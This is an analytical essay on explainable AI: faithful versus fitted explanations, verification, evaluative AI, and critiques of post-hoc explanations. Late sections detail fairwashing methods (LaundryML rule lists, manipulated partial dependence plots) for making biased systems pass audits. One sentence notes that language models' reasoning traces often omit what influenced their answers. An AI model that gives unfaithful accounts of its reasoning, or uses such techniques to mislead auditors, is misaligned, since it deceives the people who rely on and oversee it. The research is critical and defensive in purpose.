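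A cherry-picked explanation contains only true statements but leaves out important ones. In the example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if three things had together been different: a higher income, ten more years in the same job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank deliberately conceals that the system would also have approved the same application from a man. Cherry-picking can also happen without any intent to deceive. In the running example, if the software chooses whichever true reasons the officer finds easiest to accept, it will mention the debt ratio once the officer has learned about it, but leave out the postcode, which the officer finds harder to believe. The officer then never learns that addresses affect decisions.

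The definition and the list therefore conflict. In the list, Martens and colleagues condemn unfaithful and cherry-picked explanations, but these often best fit a mistaken user's beliefs. They need to require faithfulness separately, because their definition does not.

### Explanations that fit because they hide something

One of their own cases shows the danger. A doctor follows flawed advice about a treatment because nothing in the explanation contradicts the doctor's mental model, although the system's actual reasoning does. Suppose the system recommends a drug largely because of the hospital where the patient was treated, but the explanation mentions only age and blood pressure. The doctor knows enough medicine to see that the hospital is a poor reason. Leaving it out makes the explanation seem convincing and removes the one clue that would have let the doctor use that knowledge. The lender's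 "financial profile" panel has the same effect on the loan officer.

Even an accurate explanation can mislead users if it fits what they already believe. In another case from Martens and colleagues, a system predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending, and the explanation lists the most important features as unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. Those features may have mattered most, but the judge fits them into a familiar story about dangerous people, overlooks the prediction and throws out a plea agreement.

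*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) applies confirmation bias, the well-documented tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, to a hypothetical hiring decision. Suppose an explanation attributes one candidate's predicted performance to a PhD and another's to an online course certificate. A recruiter who already believes that PhDs make good employees will feel surer of the first prediction and hire that candidate, even though the explanation gives no reason to think that prediction is more reliable.

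Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) looked for effects of this kind in two studies, one with laypeople playing an investment game and one with real-estate professionals estimating listing prices for German apartments. Participants made decisions without predictions, with unexplained predictions, or with predictions and feature attributions. According to the working paper, *Expl(AI)ned*, the explanations changed how much weight people gave each piece of information. People's beliefs about which information mattered also changed, but unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. If they are right, an explanation that confirms a mistaken belief will probably strengthen it, and one that challenges the belief will have less effect than it should.

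People may also assume that a system thinks as they do. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that participants projected their own beliefs onto a system that classified images. Because people are good at recognising images, they are likely to overestimate such a system. The researchers used a mathematical model of the user to choose examples that would help people predict the system's answers, and suitable examples reduced the projection. They used what they knew about users' beliefs to correct an error that explanations fitted to those beliefs would have left in place.

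Jacovi and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the user's mental model to be consistent with the system's further behavior, whatever the user believed beforehand.

### Fitting the selection and keeping the content true

Supporters of fit can accept all this and still use the user's mental model to choose an explanation's vocabulary and what it includes, as long as the content is faithful. Expressing the debt ratio as money owed, for example, loses nothing important. Choosing what to include without misleading the user is harder, as unintentional cherry-picking suggests.

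*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a language model that was right about 85 per cent of the time. A feature-attribution method highlighted the ten words that had contributed most to each prediction. A second, much simpler program used people's comments on a few sample reviews to learn which words they would consider relevant, and greyed out the rest. This kept the greyed-out words visible; the researchers note that hiding them altogether would make the explanation less faithful.

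In the second of two experiments, with 161 participants, the program learned from a panel of earlier participants. Half the reviews were ones that the system had misjudged. When each participant saw a random set of reviews, the results were encouraging:

| | Ordinary highlighting | Selective highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

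Going by the figures, participants agreed with the system's correct predictions about as often as before, so they had not simply become more sceptical. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use because the system would make fewer errors. If the same rates held at 85 per cent accuracy, people's judgements would improve by about three percentage points instead of seven. Neither this experiment nor the first showed a gain when all participants saw one fixed set of reviews. The first experiment had 118 participants, and those who saw selective explanations had supplied their own comments.

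Lai and colleagues suggest a reason for the improvement. When the system was wrong, selection raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent. This made the explanations better evidence about the review, but not necessarily about the system. The greyed-out words included "this", "movie" and "cast", which don't help a reader judge a review but had influenced the predictions. Someone trying to predict the system would need to pay attention to those words. Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose in both experiments, but the researchers did not test whether participants could predict the system, so the ratings cannot show that anyone understood it better.

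Asking users what they find relevant also has practical limits. In the first experiment, participants who had to write down important words themselves named mostly positive ones. The program then treated "best" and "like" as irrelevant and greyed them out.

Lai and colleagues recommend selecting features by relevance only in some cases. They suggest prioritizing features the user would find surprising when the user is looking for errors in a system, and features the applicant could change when explaining a refused loan. These criteria can produce opposite explanations. The loan officer considers postcodes irrelevant, so selection by relevance would grey out the postcode, while selection by surprise would put it first. An auditor would also want to see the postcode, since it may correlate with race.

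The proposed division of labour therefore works for vocabulary but only partly for choosing which facts to include. It is safe to choose facts that correct the user's mistakes, as the planner does in model reconciliation. But choosing facts to suit the user's preferences can leave out those same corrections, even if everything the explanation says is true.

### Making the system reason as people expect

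An explanation could be both faithful and familiar if the system itself used the reasons people expect. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) introduced importance alignment, a measure of how far a system does this. They studied systems that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In an existing dataset, people had written sentences that fooled such a system, then explained why the correct answer was right and why they thought the system had gone wrong.

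The researchers used these explanations to estimate how important people expected each word to be. They then used integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method, to estimate how much each word had actually influenced a system. For each example they calculated the correlation r between the two sets of scores, and a second correlation r′ using an explanation written for a different example. Leaving aside a statistical transformation,

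importance alignment = average of (r − r′).

Subtracting r′ removes agreement that would arise with any explanation, for instance because a system always gives weight to words in certain positions. A score of zero means the system matches people's expectations no better than chance.

Prasad and colleagues compared eight systems, including smaller and larger versions of three language models. They measured alignment on 60 examples for which three of the researchers had judged by hand which words each explanation pointed to. The smaller versions averaged 0.34 and the larger ones 0.23, and the smaller version of a model called BERT scored highest, at 0.39. A very simple system that ignored word order scored only 0.04, so small size alone did not ensure good alignment. That system was also inaccurate. Among the other seven, the researchers found no significant correlation between alignment and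 accuracy on these examples.

They had also hoped that well-aligned systems would rely less on crude shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from the previous one whenever all its words appear there, but they found no such relationship. The evidence is also limited because the comparison used only examples that the systems got wrong, and because people had written their explanations about a different system. All eight systems are tiny by 2026 standards, so the difference between smaller and larger versions may not extend to current models.

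Prasad and colleagues consider alignment a worthy goal even if it makes systems less accurate at first, because earlier research found that people with correct mental models of a system made better decisions with its help. They did not train any system to be more aligned, so they did not measure how much accuracy would be lost. Miller similarly suggests that a system that takes actions might choose one that is less likely to achieve its goal if an observer would find that action easier to understand.

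An aligned system would also be easier to predict without any explanation, because it would behave as people expect. This is useful in practice, but *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that studies which ignore the effect may reach misleading conclusions about which explanation methods work best.

Whether alignment is worth its drawbacks depends on how accurate people's expectations are. A system that detects fake hotel reviews is useful largely because it finds patterns that people miss, and training it to use only the words people expect would remove that advantage. The lender's system would similarly become less accurate if it were rebuilt around income and income predicted repayment less well than what the system used before.

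## The view that explanations should help users check the answer

Explanations can help people understand a system by correcting their beliefs about it or by fitting those beliefs. Some researchers think understanding the system is usually the wrong aim when a person has a decision to make. A loan officer, for example, could predict the lender's system perfectly and still not know which of its refusals are mistakes.

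### The verification argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. Fok and Weld count decisions as improved only when the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

An explanation can meet this standard without being faithful. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out an argument for it afterwards. The argument is not how they found the answer, but if it is sound, other people can use it to check the answer. A printout of every numerical weight in a large system would be faithful but useless for checking. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, although they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

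The same kind of explanation can help users check an answer in one task but not in another. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer at a glance. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

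A bad reason can sometimes show that an answer is wrong, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps in practice. Systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. They also sometimes give a poor reason for a correct answer, which may lead the user to reject it. Even a user who avoids that error has to solve the problem from scratch.

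Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and systems together did better than either alone. This was also true in three of the other 24, but in those three people did just as well when they saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The pattern fits the theory, but it is not an independent test because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published.

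In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a similar idea in five experiments with mazes. Explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers about easy mazes, but they helped with harder ones, especially when the explanations were easy to read. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of solving the maze themselves and the temptation to accept the answer unchecked.

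### A maze and a medical risk score

Suppose a system is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. It answers yes and draws one. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. The user can check this by following the line, without knowing how the system found the route or how often it makes mistakes.

Checking has limits even in the maze example. If the proposed route crosses a wall, the user learns only that this route fails, since there may be another. The task also becomes harder to check if the maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest. A route to one exit does not show how far away the others are, so Fok and Weld suggest that the system would have to show the shortest route to each.

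Suppose a hospital system estimates that a patient has a 30 per cent risk of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within a day. It lists a fast heartbeat, a high temperature and the patient's age as the main factors. The doctor can confirm all three from the chart and knows they are sensible reasons for concern, but they would be equally sensible reasons for an estimate of 10 or 60 per cent. Waiting a day would not show which estimate was right either, because the patient could stay well under any of them.

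The hospital can check such scores only over many patients. If 200 patients each receive a score of 30 per cent, about 60 of them should develop sepsis. That comparison tests the system's record without using the list of factors.

Explanations may also fail to reveal that a medical system is biased. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. When a biased system gave them predictions with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

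### Evidence for and against each option

If an explanation can't prove an answer right, a system could help people reach their own answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always announces the best decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk to over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Most explainable AI nevertheless works like Bluster.

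Miller argues that when a system recommends a diagnosis, the doctor has to work out why it did so as well as what is causing the patient's symptoms. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", directly helps the doctor find the cause. In one example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against, but the doctor makes the diagnosis.

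Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this approach using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x,

weight of evidence = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. For example, if 40 per cent of borrowers who default have a very high debt ratio, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay, a very high ratio is four times as common among defaulters and so supports a prediction of default.

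In their main experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The system's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence on it, while another saw the evidence on all three price ranges but no prediction.

| | Prediction shown | Evidence on all options, no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
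| Disagreed with the system when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |

The second group also estimated the likelihood of each price range more accurately, and took about the same time. But the benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, withholding the prediction would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 76 per cent of the time, even if people found the correct answer every extra time they avoided one of its errors.

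Evidence can also mislead. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one house pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three options chose it, but the true price was high. Even without a recommendation, they still depended on the system because it supplied the evidence.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. But recommendations led people to accept a theme on weaker evidence, while people who explored evidence without one required about as much evidence as those who had no AI help. In a criminal investigation, accepting weaker evidence could lead to more false accusations.

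Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions when a person is accountable and has time to think. He concedes that the approach will probably take more mental effort and that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing such systems on formal models of argument, so that users can challenge the evidence and several systems can debate the options.

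### Explaining the formula instead of the language model

Sarkar (2024) applies similar reasoning to chatbots in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Sarkar denies that language models can report how they produced an answer, but thinks users mostly need decision support anyway. They want to know whether the output is correct, how to fix it if it isn't, and whether they can trust it.

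Sarkar's example is a system that writes spreadsheet formulas from requests in ordinary language. The user needs to know what the formula does, and explaining how the language model works internally would probably just confuse them. Suppose a manager asks for total sales in the north, and the system writes a formula that adds up column D wherever column B contains "North". A plain description of the formula lets the manager notice that column D contains orders, including cancelled ones, rather than completed sales. The description has to be faithful to the formula. This is much easier than being faithful to the language model, because a formula has a fixed meaning that ordinary software can translate into words.

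For factual answers, Sarkar recommends citations that users can follow. New York lawyers once submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases. Searching those databases would have shown that the cases did not exist. Sarkar also suggests that a chatbot could give arguments for and against its answer to make the user think, as long as it warns that these arguments do not explain how it reached the answer.

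The reasons language models give for their answers often do little to help users check them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. The students judged 83.6 per cent correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. The study was small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the justifications gave the students little help, even though mathematical answers can be checked.

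In larger tests that used language models as judges, Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write justifications that were worse at exposing the models' errors. Rewording the justifications did not help, but two methods that added outside information did. One compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem, and the other used an external fact-check. This supports Sarkar's preference for checks that do not depend on the original answer.

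### Giving up on explaining black boxes

Afroogh and colleagues go further in their February 2026 paper, arguing that the field's central mistake is trying to explain black boxes, meaning systems whose workings people cannot follow. Many methods explain such a system by building a simpler model that imitates it. They argue that if the imitation were complete and faithful, the original would not be a black box and would need no separate explanation. If the imitation is incomplete or unfaithful, users cannot tell where it is wrong. Afroogh and colleagues would prefer developers to build interpretable systems, or experts to verify a system's outputs and certify its performance.

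This dilemma would also count against street maps, which are useful even though they leave out most of a city. An incomplete explanation can likewise improve a user's predictions. The argument does show, though, that researchers need to test the imitation as well as the system.

They argue for certification partly by comparing it with medicine. Doctors have safely used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials have shown that it works. Patients rely on their doctors without studying pharmacology. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, similarly point out that people may trust a system because of its past performance or its developers' reputation, without any explanation.

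Their other recommendation is closer to the view they reject. A doctor who can read an interpretable system has an accurate picture of its reasoning, which is what supporters of correction want.

### The reply from the correction view

Certification can establish how well a system performs on average, but a doctor has to make decisions about particular patients. Suppose that half of the 200 patients with a 30 per cent risk score were on a surgical ward and half were on a general ward. If 45 surgical patients and 15 general patients developed sepsis, the total would be 60, as predicted, but the score would be much too low for the surgical ward and much too high for the general ward. A doctor who knows this has a mental model of the system and can allow for the error.

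The critics accept much of this. Fok and Weld describe photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it tends to fail there. Miller's criteria for good decision support include helping people understand how a tool works and when it fails.

They could reply that users can learn where a system fails from its track record, without knowing how it works. A photographer doesn't need to know how a light meter works to use one, and a hospital can publish a system's error rates for each ward. This functional knowledge is often enough as long as new cases resemble old ones.

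A good track record is less useful when conditions change. Afroogh and colleagues describe sepsis prediction models that detected patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of the disease. A system might, for example, learn to raise its score whenever doctors ordered a certain blood test, because they usually ordered it when they already suspected sepsis. Its record would look excellent until the hospital began giving the test to everyone. Past results would not have warned doctors of this problem, but knowing that the system relied on test orders would have. The comparison with paracetamol does not hold here, since a drug's chemistry does not depend on hospital procedures.

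Afroogh and colleagues use the sepsis case as evidence against explanations, because the ones doctors received encouraged them to rely on the models too much. This overreliance is a good reason to reject those explanations, but it also shows why someone needed to find out what the predictions were really based on.

The reasons can matter even when the answer is right. Suppose the lender's system refuses an applicant who would have defaulted, but does so because of the applicant's postcode. A check against repayment records would count this refusal as correct, but an auditor looking for racial discrimination still needs to know about the postcode, and so does an applicant who wants to contest the decision. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases and accept that explanations may be useful for audits, debugging and legal rights to an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues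 also want developers to keep studying how their systems work.

### Which tasks each side wins

The verification view is strongest when an explanation lets users check an answer more easily than they could solve the problem themselves. Examples include routes through mazes, facts with trustworthy sources and short spreadsheet formulas. For these tasks, knowing how the system actually reasoned adds little to the user's decision about whether to accept the answer. The advantage shrinks as checking takes more work, for example when the answer is a long computer program instead of a short formula.

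The correction view is the better one when people must supervise predictions they cannot check while conditions change, or when they need to audit or contest the reasons for a decision. This is often the case with medical risk scores and loan decisions. If conditions are stable and the only question is whether to follow the system, a detailed record of its errors may help a doctor or loan officer more than an account of its reasoning.

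Evidence for and against each option can help with decisions that cannot be checked quickly, such as a difficult diagnosis. A doctor can confirm that a lesion is itchy and use medical knowledge to judge whether that matters. But if the system has found a pattern unknown to medicine, the doctor cannot judge how much weight it deserves from the patient alone. The doctor also needs to know where the pattern came from and whether it holds for similar patients.

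## The critique of explanations that only appear transparent

Users need an explanation that contains something true and relevant, whether they want to understand a system or just check its answer. Critics of explainable AI argue that many explanations contain nothing of the kind and only make the system look transparent. Explanations can create this appearance in four ways.

| How the appearance arises | Example from the lender | What would expose it |
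|---|---|---|
| The explanation has no content | "Our system carefully assessed your full financial profile." | The same sentence would suit an approval |
| The explanation is unfaithful | "We refused you because of your income." | Changing the income and seeing the same refusal |
| The explanation is true but selected to mislead | "Your debt ratio was too high." The lender deliberately leaves out the postcode. | Changing the postcode and seeing an approval |
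| The explanation is faithful but misread | "A debt ratio five points lower would have been enough for this applicant." The officer gives everyone the same advice. | Asking the officer to predict other decisions |

*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) uses the term "false transparency" for long rationales, charts and dashboards that give an impression of openness but do not help anyone trace the evidence, examine the assumptions or contest the decision. For example, a lender could send a refused applicant twelve pages of charts that contain no claim the applicant could dispute.

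Unfaithful explanations include wrong guesses by a separate explanation program and reasoning traces that leave out what influenced a language model's answer. Such omissions are common. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that 11 models acknowledged these influences only 20.7 per cent of the time by default.

A company can also mislead people without making a false statement, because several different explanations may fit the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Martens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan application it would have approved from a man. The bank could hide this preference by telling the applicant instead that doubling their income would have secured the loan.

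Even a faithful explanation can mislead users. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) warns that people may apply an explanation of one decision to cases it does not cover, or mistake a correlation in the training data for a cause. A loan officer might conclude, for example, that living in a certain postcode makes people default. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a related failure, a "transparency gloss", in which an explanation reveals a system's inner workings but users find them arbitrary or cannot relate them to the task.

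### Why every imitation is wrong somewhere

Much of the critique concerns post-hoc explanations that use a simple program to imitate a complicated system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". Like Afroogh and colleagues later, Rudin reasons that a perfect imitation would leave nothing to explain, because it could replace the original. If the lender still needs the original, the imitation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90 per cent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and the officer cannot tell who they are.

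Even matching the outputs would not be enough, because two programs can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model whose inputs included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. An imitation can therefore make a system look more or less biased than it is. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

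Saliency maps can leave out so much that they explain almost nothing. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Each map shows which parts of the picture mattered but not how the system used them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers do not notice that the map for a wrong label would look much the same.

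Rudin's argument works against programs that stand in for the whole system, but not against partial statements about it. "The system ignores income" is completely true of the lender's system, yet nobody could decide who gets a loan from that alone. An imitation that fails for 10 per cent of applicants can also be useful for the other 90 per cent. An officer who knew that it failed only for self-employed applicants could rely on it for everyone else, but users rarely have this information.

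Rudin recommends systems simple enough to need no separate explanation, and doubts that they are usually much less accurate than complex ones. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. This evidence comes from data with meaningful features, such as age or debt ratio, so it applies better to loan applications than to photographs or conversation.

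### Insincere reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023) object in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that post-hoc explanations are insincere, by which they mean that explanation methods search for a reason that fits the decision, whether or not that reason produced it.

They compare such a method to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk does not know, but looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The clerk tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the same search would have turned up the T-shirt. A clerk knows enough about judges to dismiss that reason, but an algorithm that only looks for patterns cannot rule it out. It would be more honest to admit that nobody knows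 why the judge refused, and to add that a diploma might have helped.

Their main example is LIME, a widely used method that makes many small changes to one case, records the system's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. The formula is reliable only for cases similar to that one. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school whose system selects applicants by their grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test. According to a formula that works well for average applicants, someone with an excellent score of 175 needs a grade average of only about 3.0, but the system requires 3.4. LIME could avoid this error by fitting a new formula to that applicant, but then different applicants would receive different rules. Applicants who compared their rules would find that one person's rule did not explain another's result.

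This last objection goes too far. The system in the example draws a curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. Because the slope varies along the curve, two applicants can receive different formulas that are both accurate for people like themselves. The school misleads them only if it presents a local formula as its general rule, although a short rejection letter could easily give that impression.

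The charge of insincerity is more convincing when people have to act on the reasons they receive. Babic and Cohen discuss an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that a lender owes a refused applicant a legitimate reason, but not necessarily the actual one. A low credit score or a short work history would be acceptable if it fitted the data, while race would not. In reply, Babic and Cohen imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap between them had grown too wide. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the next time they meet thick cloud, the follower will not expect the leader to slow down, and they may collide. Similarly, a loan applicant who is wrongly told that their income was too low may work to raise it and be refused again.

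Legitimate reasons can also hide discrimination. In another of their examples, a racist judge gives Black defendants harsher sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never uses that reason against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, so someone has to compare cases to see the pattern.

The law tolerates some insincerity from human judges because they often cannot know their own motives. Babic and Cohen see no reason to extend this tolerance to algorithms, since simple ones can be built to show the actual basis for their decisions. Unlike Rudin, they stress that choosing a simple system sometimes means accepting less accuracy, for instance in medicine, and they want institutions to face that choice openly. Reviewing their article for Jotwell in 2025, the legal scholar Nicholson Price extends the worry about insincerity to chatbots, which readily answer when a user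 asks why they gave a certain reply.

### Reasons without commitments

A common defence of insincere explanations is that people do no better. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Most participants did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. If people also invent their reasons afterwards, it seems unfair to demand more from AI.

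One philosophical answer is that people tend to act in line with the reasons they give. In follow-up experiments, participants who chose again between the same faces kept picking the one they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another study, participants rated a policy statement, and some then received false feedback that reversed their answer. Many accepted the reversed opinion as their own, and the change often persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

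Social pressure reinforces this habit. If a recruiter rejects one candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, colleagues will object. A stated reason therefore works partly as a promise. Even if it did not cause the first decision, it may influence later ones, which makes the recruiter easier to predict.

There is no such promise when a program explains another system's decisions. If the lender's explanation program wrongly cites income, the system still ignores income, and the explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. But the applicant receives a reason in the form people use with one another and is likely to assume that it will guide future decisions. Their trust is misplaced because it depends on a commitment that only people make when they give reasons. More human-sounding explanations could make this worse, so the argument implies that developers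 should tell people that the commitment is missing.

The argument does not show that human explanations are always more reliable. People sometimes fail to act on their stated reasons, and the argument does not rest on a direct test of whose explanations predict decisions better. An institution such as the lender could also supply the missing commitment by promising to review any decision that contradicted its stated reasons. If it kept that promise, applicants could rely on those reasons more safely. The argument is also less clear for a language model that both decides and explains, since a reason it has written can affect what it writes next in the same conversation.

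### How a biased system gets a clean explanation

Explanations can mislead people without anyone intending it, but a company can also exploit their weaknesses on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false belief that a system respects ethical values. To show how a dishonest company could do this, they built a program called LaundryML. It works as follows:

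1. The company runs its unfair system on a group of people, such as applicants who have complained, and records the decisions.
2. LaundryML searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate those decisions but treat different groups more equally.
3. The company chooses a convenient list, shows it to the applicants or an auditor, and keeps using the original system.

The program gives each list a score, and lower scores are better:

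score = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Here, error is the share of the system's decisions that the list gets wrong. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company chooses β, between 0 and 1, to set how much weight the search gives to looking fair, and λ to penalise long lists.

Suppose the lender approves 35 of 50 applicants from one ethnic group and 20 of 50 from another. The unfairness is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A rule list that refused five more people from the first group and approved five more from the second would have an unfairness of only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, but it would still agree with the system on 90 of the 100 decisions. All ten errors narrow the gap between the groups, which removes much of the evidence of discrimination. This makes Rudin's point about the missing 10 per cent more serious.

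Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on 1994 US census data, using a system that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The system's unfairness between men and women was 0.13. The best rule list agreed with 90.8 per cent of the system's predictions but had an unfairness of 0.058. The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where the system's unfairness was 0.17 and the list's was 0.080, but the list agreed with only 74.8 per cent of the predictions. An auditor who could compare the list with the system might notice that they disagreed for about a quarter of the people.

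Explaining one decision at a time makes fairwashing easier, because each explanation has to fit only one person. In the census data, the researchers examined 2,634 women who had received unfavourable predictions and whose nearest comparison group showed unequal treatment. For each woman, they found rules that gave the same prediction and showed no unfairness among similar people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashed explanations can also fit people outside the original group and carry over to other systems, which makes them hard to detect.

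Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether clean explanations of a biased system win people's trust. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail system should use. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a system that did the opposite, along with three sets of rules that imitated it about equally well. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the system's own rules or one of the imitations, and decided whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

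| What the student saw | Agreement with the system | Share who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules using jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

On average, only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large. The students' written comments also suggest that they based their trust mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet most of those who saw rules without race or gender still trusted the system.

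Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even if it agrees with the system in every case. Suppose that everyone who applies from one postcode rents their home, everyone who applies from another owns theirs, and a lender's system refuses everyone from the first postcode and no one else. The rule "refuse people who rent" then reproduces every decision, even though the system doesn't use housing status. Nobody would notice the difference until someone from the first postcode bought a home and applied.

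Letting people ask their own questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool for exploring different explanations of the bail system, including how it treated people of different races and genders. Only one of them trusted the system. The group was tiny, but the result is consistent with how the deception works, since it depends on the company choosing what people see.

A company can also alter the system so that a standard explanation method produces a reassuring result. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how to do this with partial dependence plots, which chart how a system's average prediction changes with one input. American insurance regulators have suggested using these plots to examine pricing models. To plot the effect of age, the method sets every customer's age to 20, averages the predicted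 claims, and repeats this for other ages. Some of the altered records describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience.

The manipulation exploits these impossible customers. The researchers train a second program to distinguish real records from artificial ones. For a record x, the modified system's output a(x) is

a(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and g(x) if x looks artificial,

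where f is the original biased system and g supplies whatever number makes the plot look right. Suppose that half the records with an age of 20 look real and have an average predicted claim of $900. If the company wants the plot to show $600, it sets g to $300, because (900 + 300) / 2 = 600. By making a similar adjustment at every age, it can flatten the whole line. Real 20-year-olds still get the original prediction because their records look real.

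In tests on car insurance claims and the COMPAS data, Xin and colleagues made plots look neutral while preserving nearly all the original predictions. Huang and Hooker, writing for business readers about the journal version of this research, call the result "interpretability arbitrage". They recommend checking the actual predictions for different groups of customers, where the bias remains visible. Even a plot that nobody has manipulated can mislead. If a feature raises predictions for half the customers and lowers them equally for the rest, the average does not change and the plot shows a flat line.

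### When a simplified explanation still helps

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not attract one another. Real molecules do, but a student who learns the law still understands something real about how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related. Biologists have used a similarly unrealistic model to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It treats the population as infinite and asexual, which makes it easier to see that sharing benefits a bat in the long run if others return the favour. Philosophers of science call these deliberate departures from the truth "idealizations".

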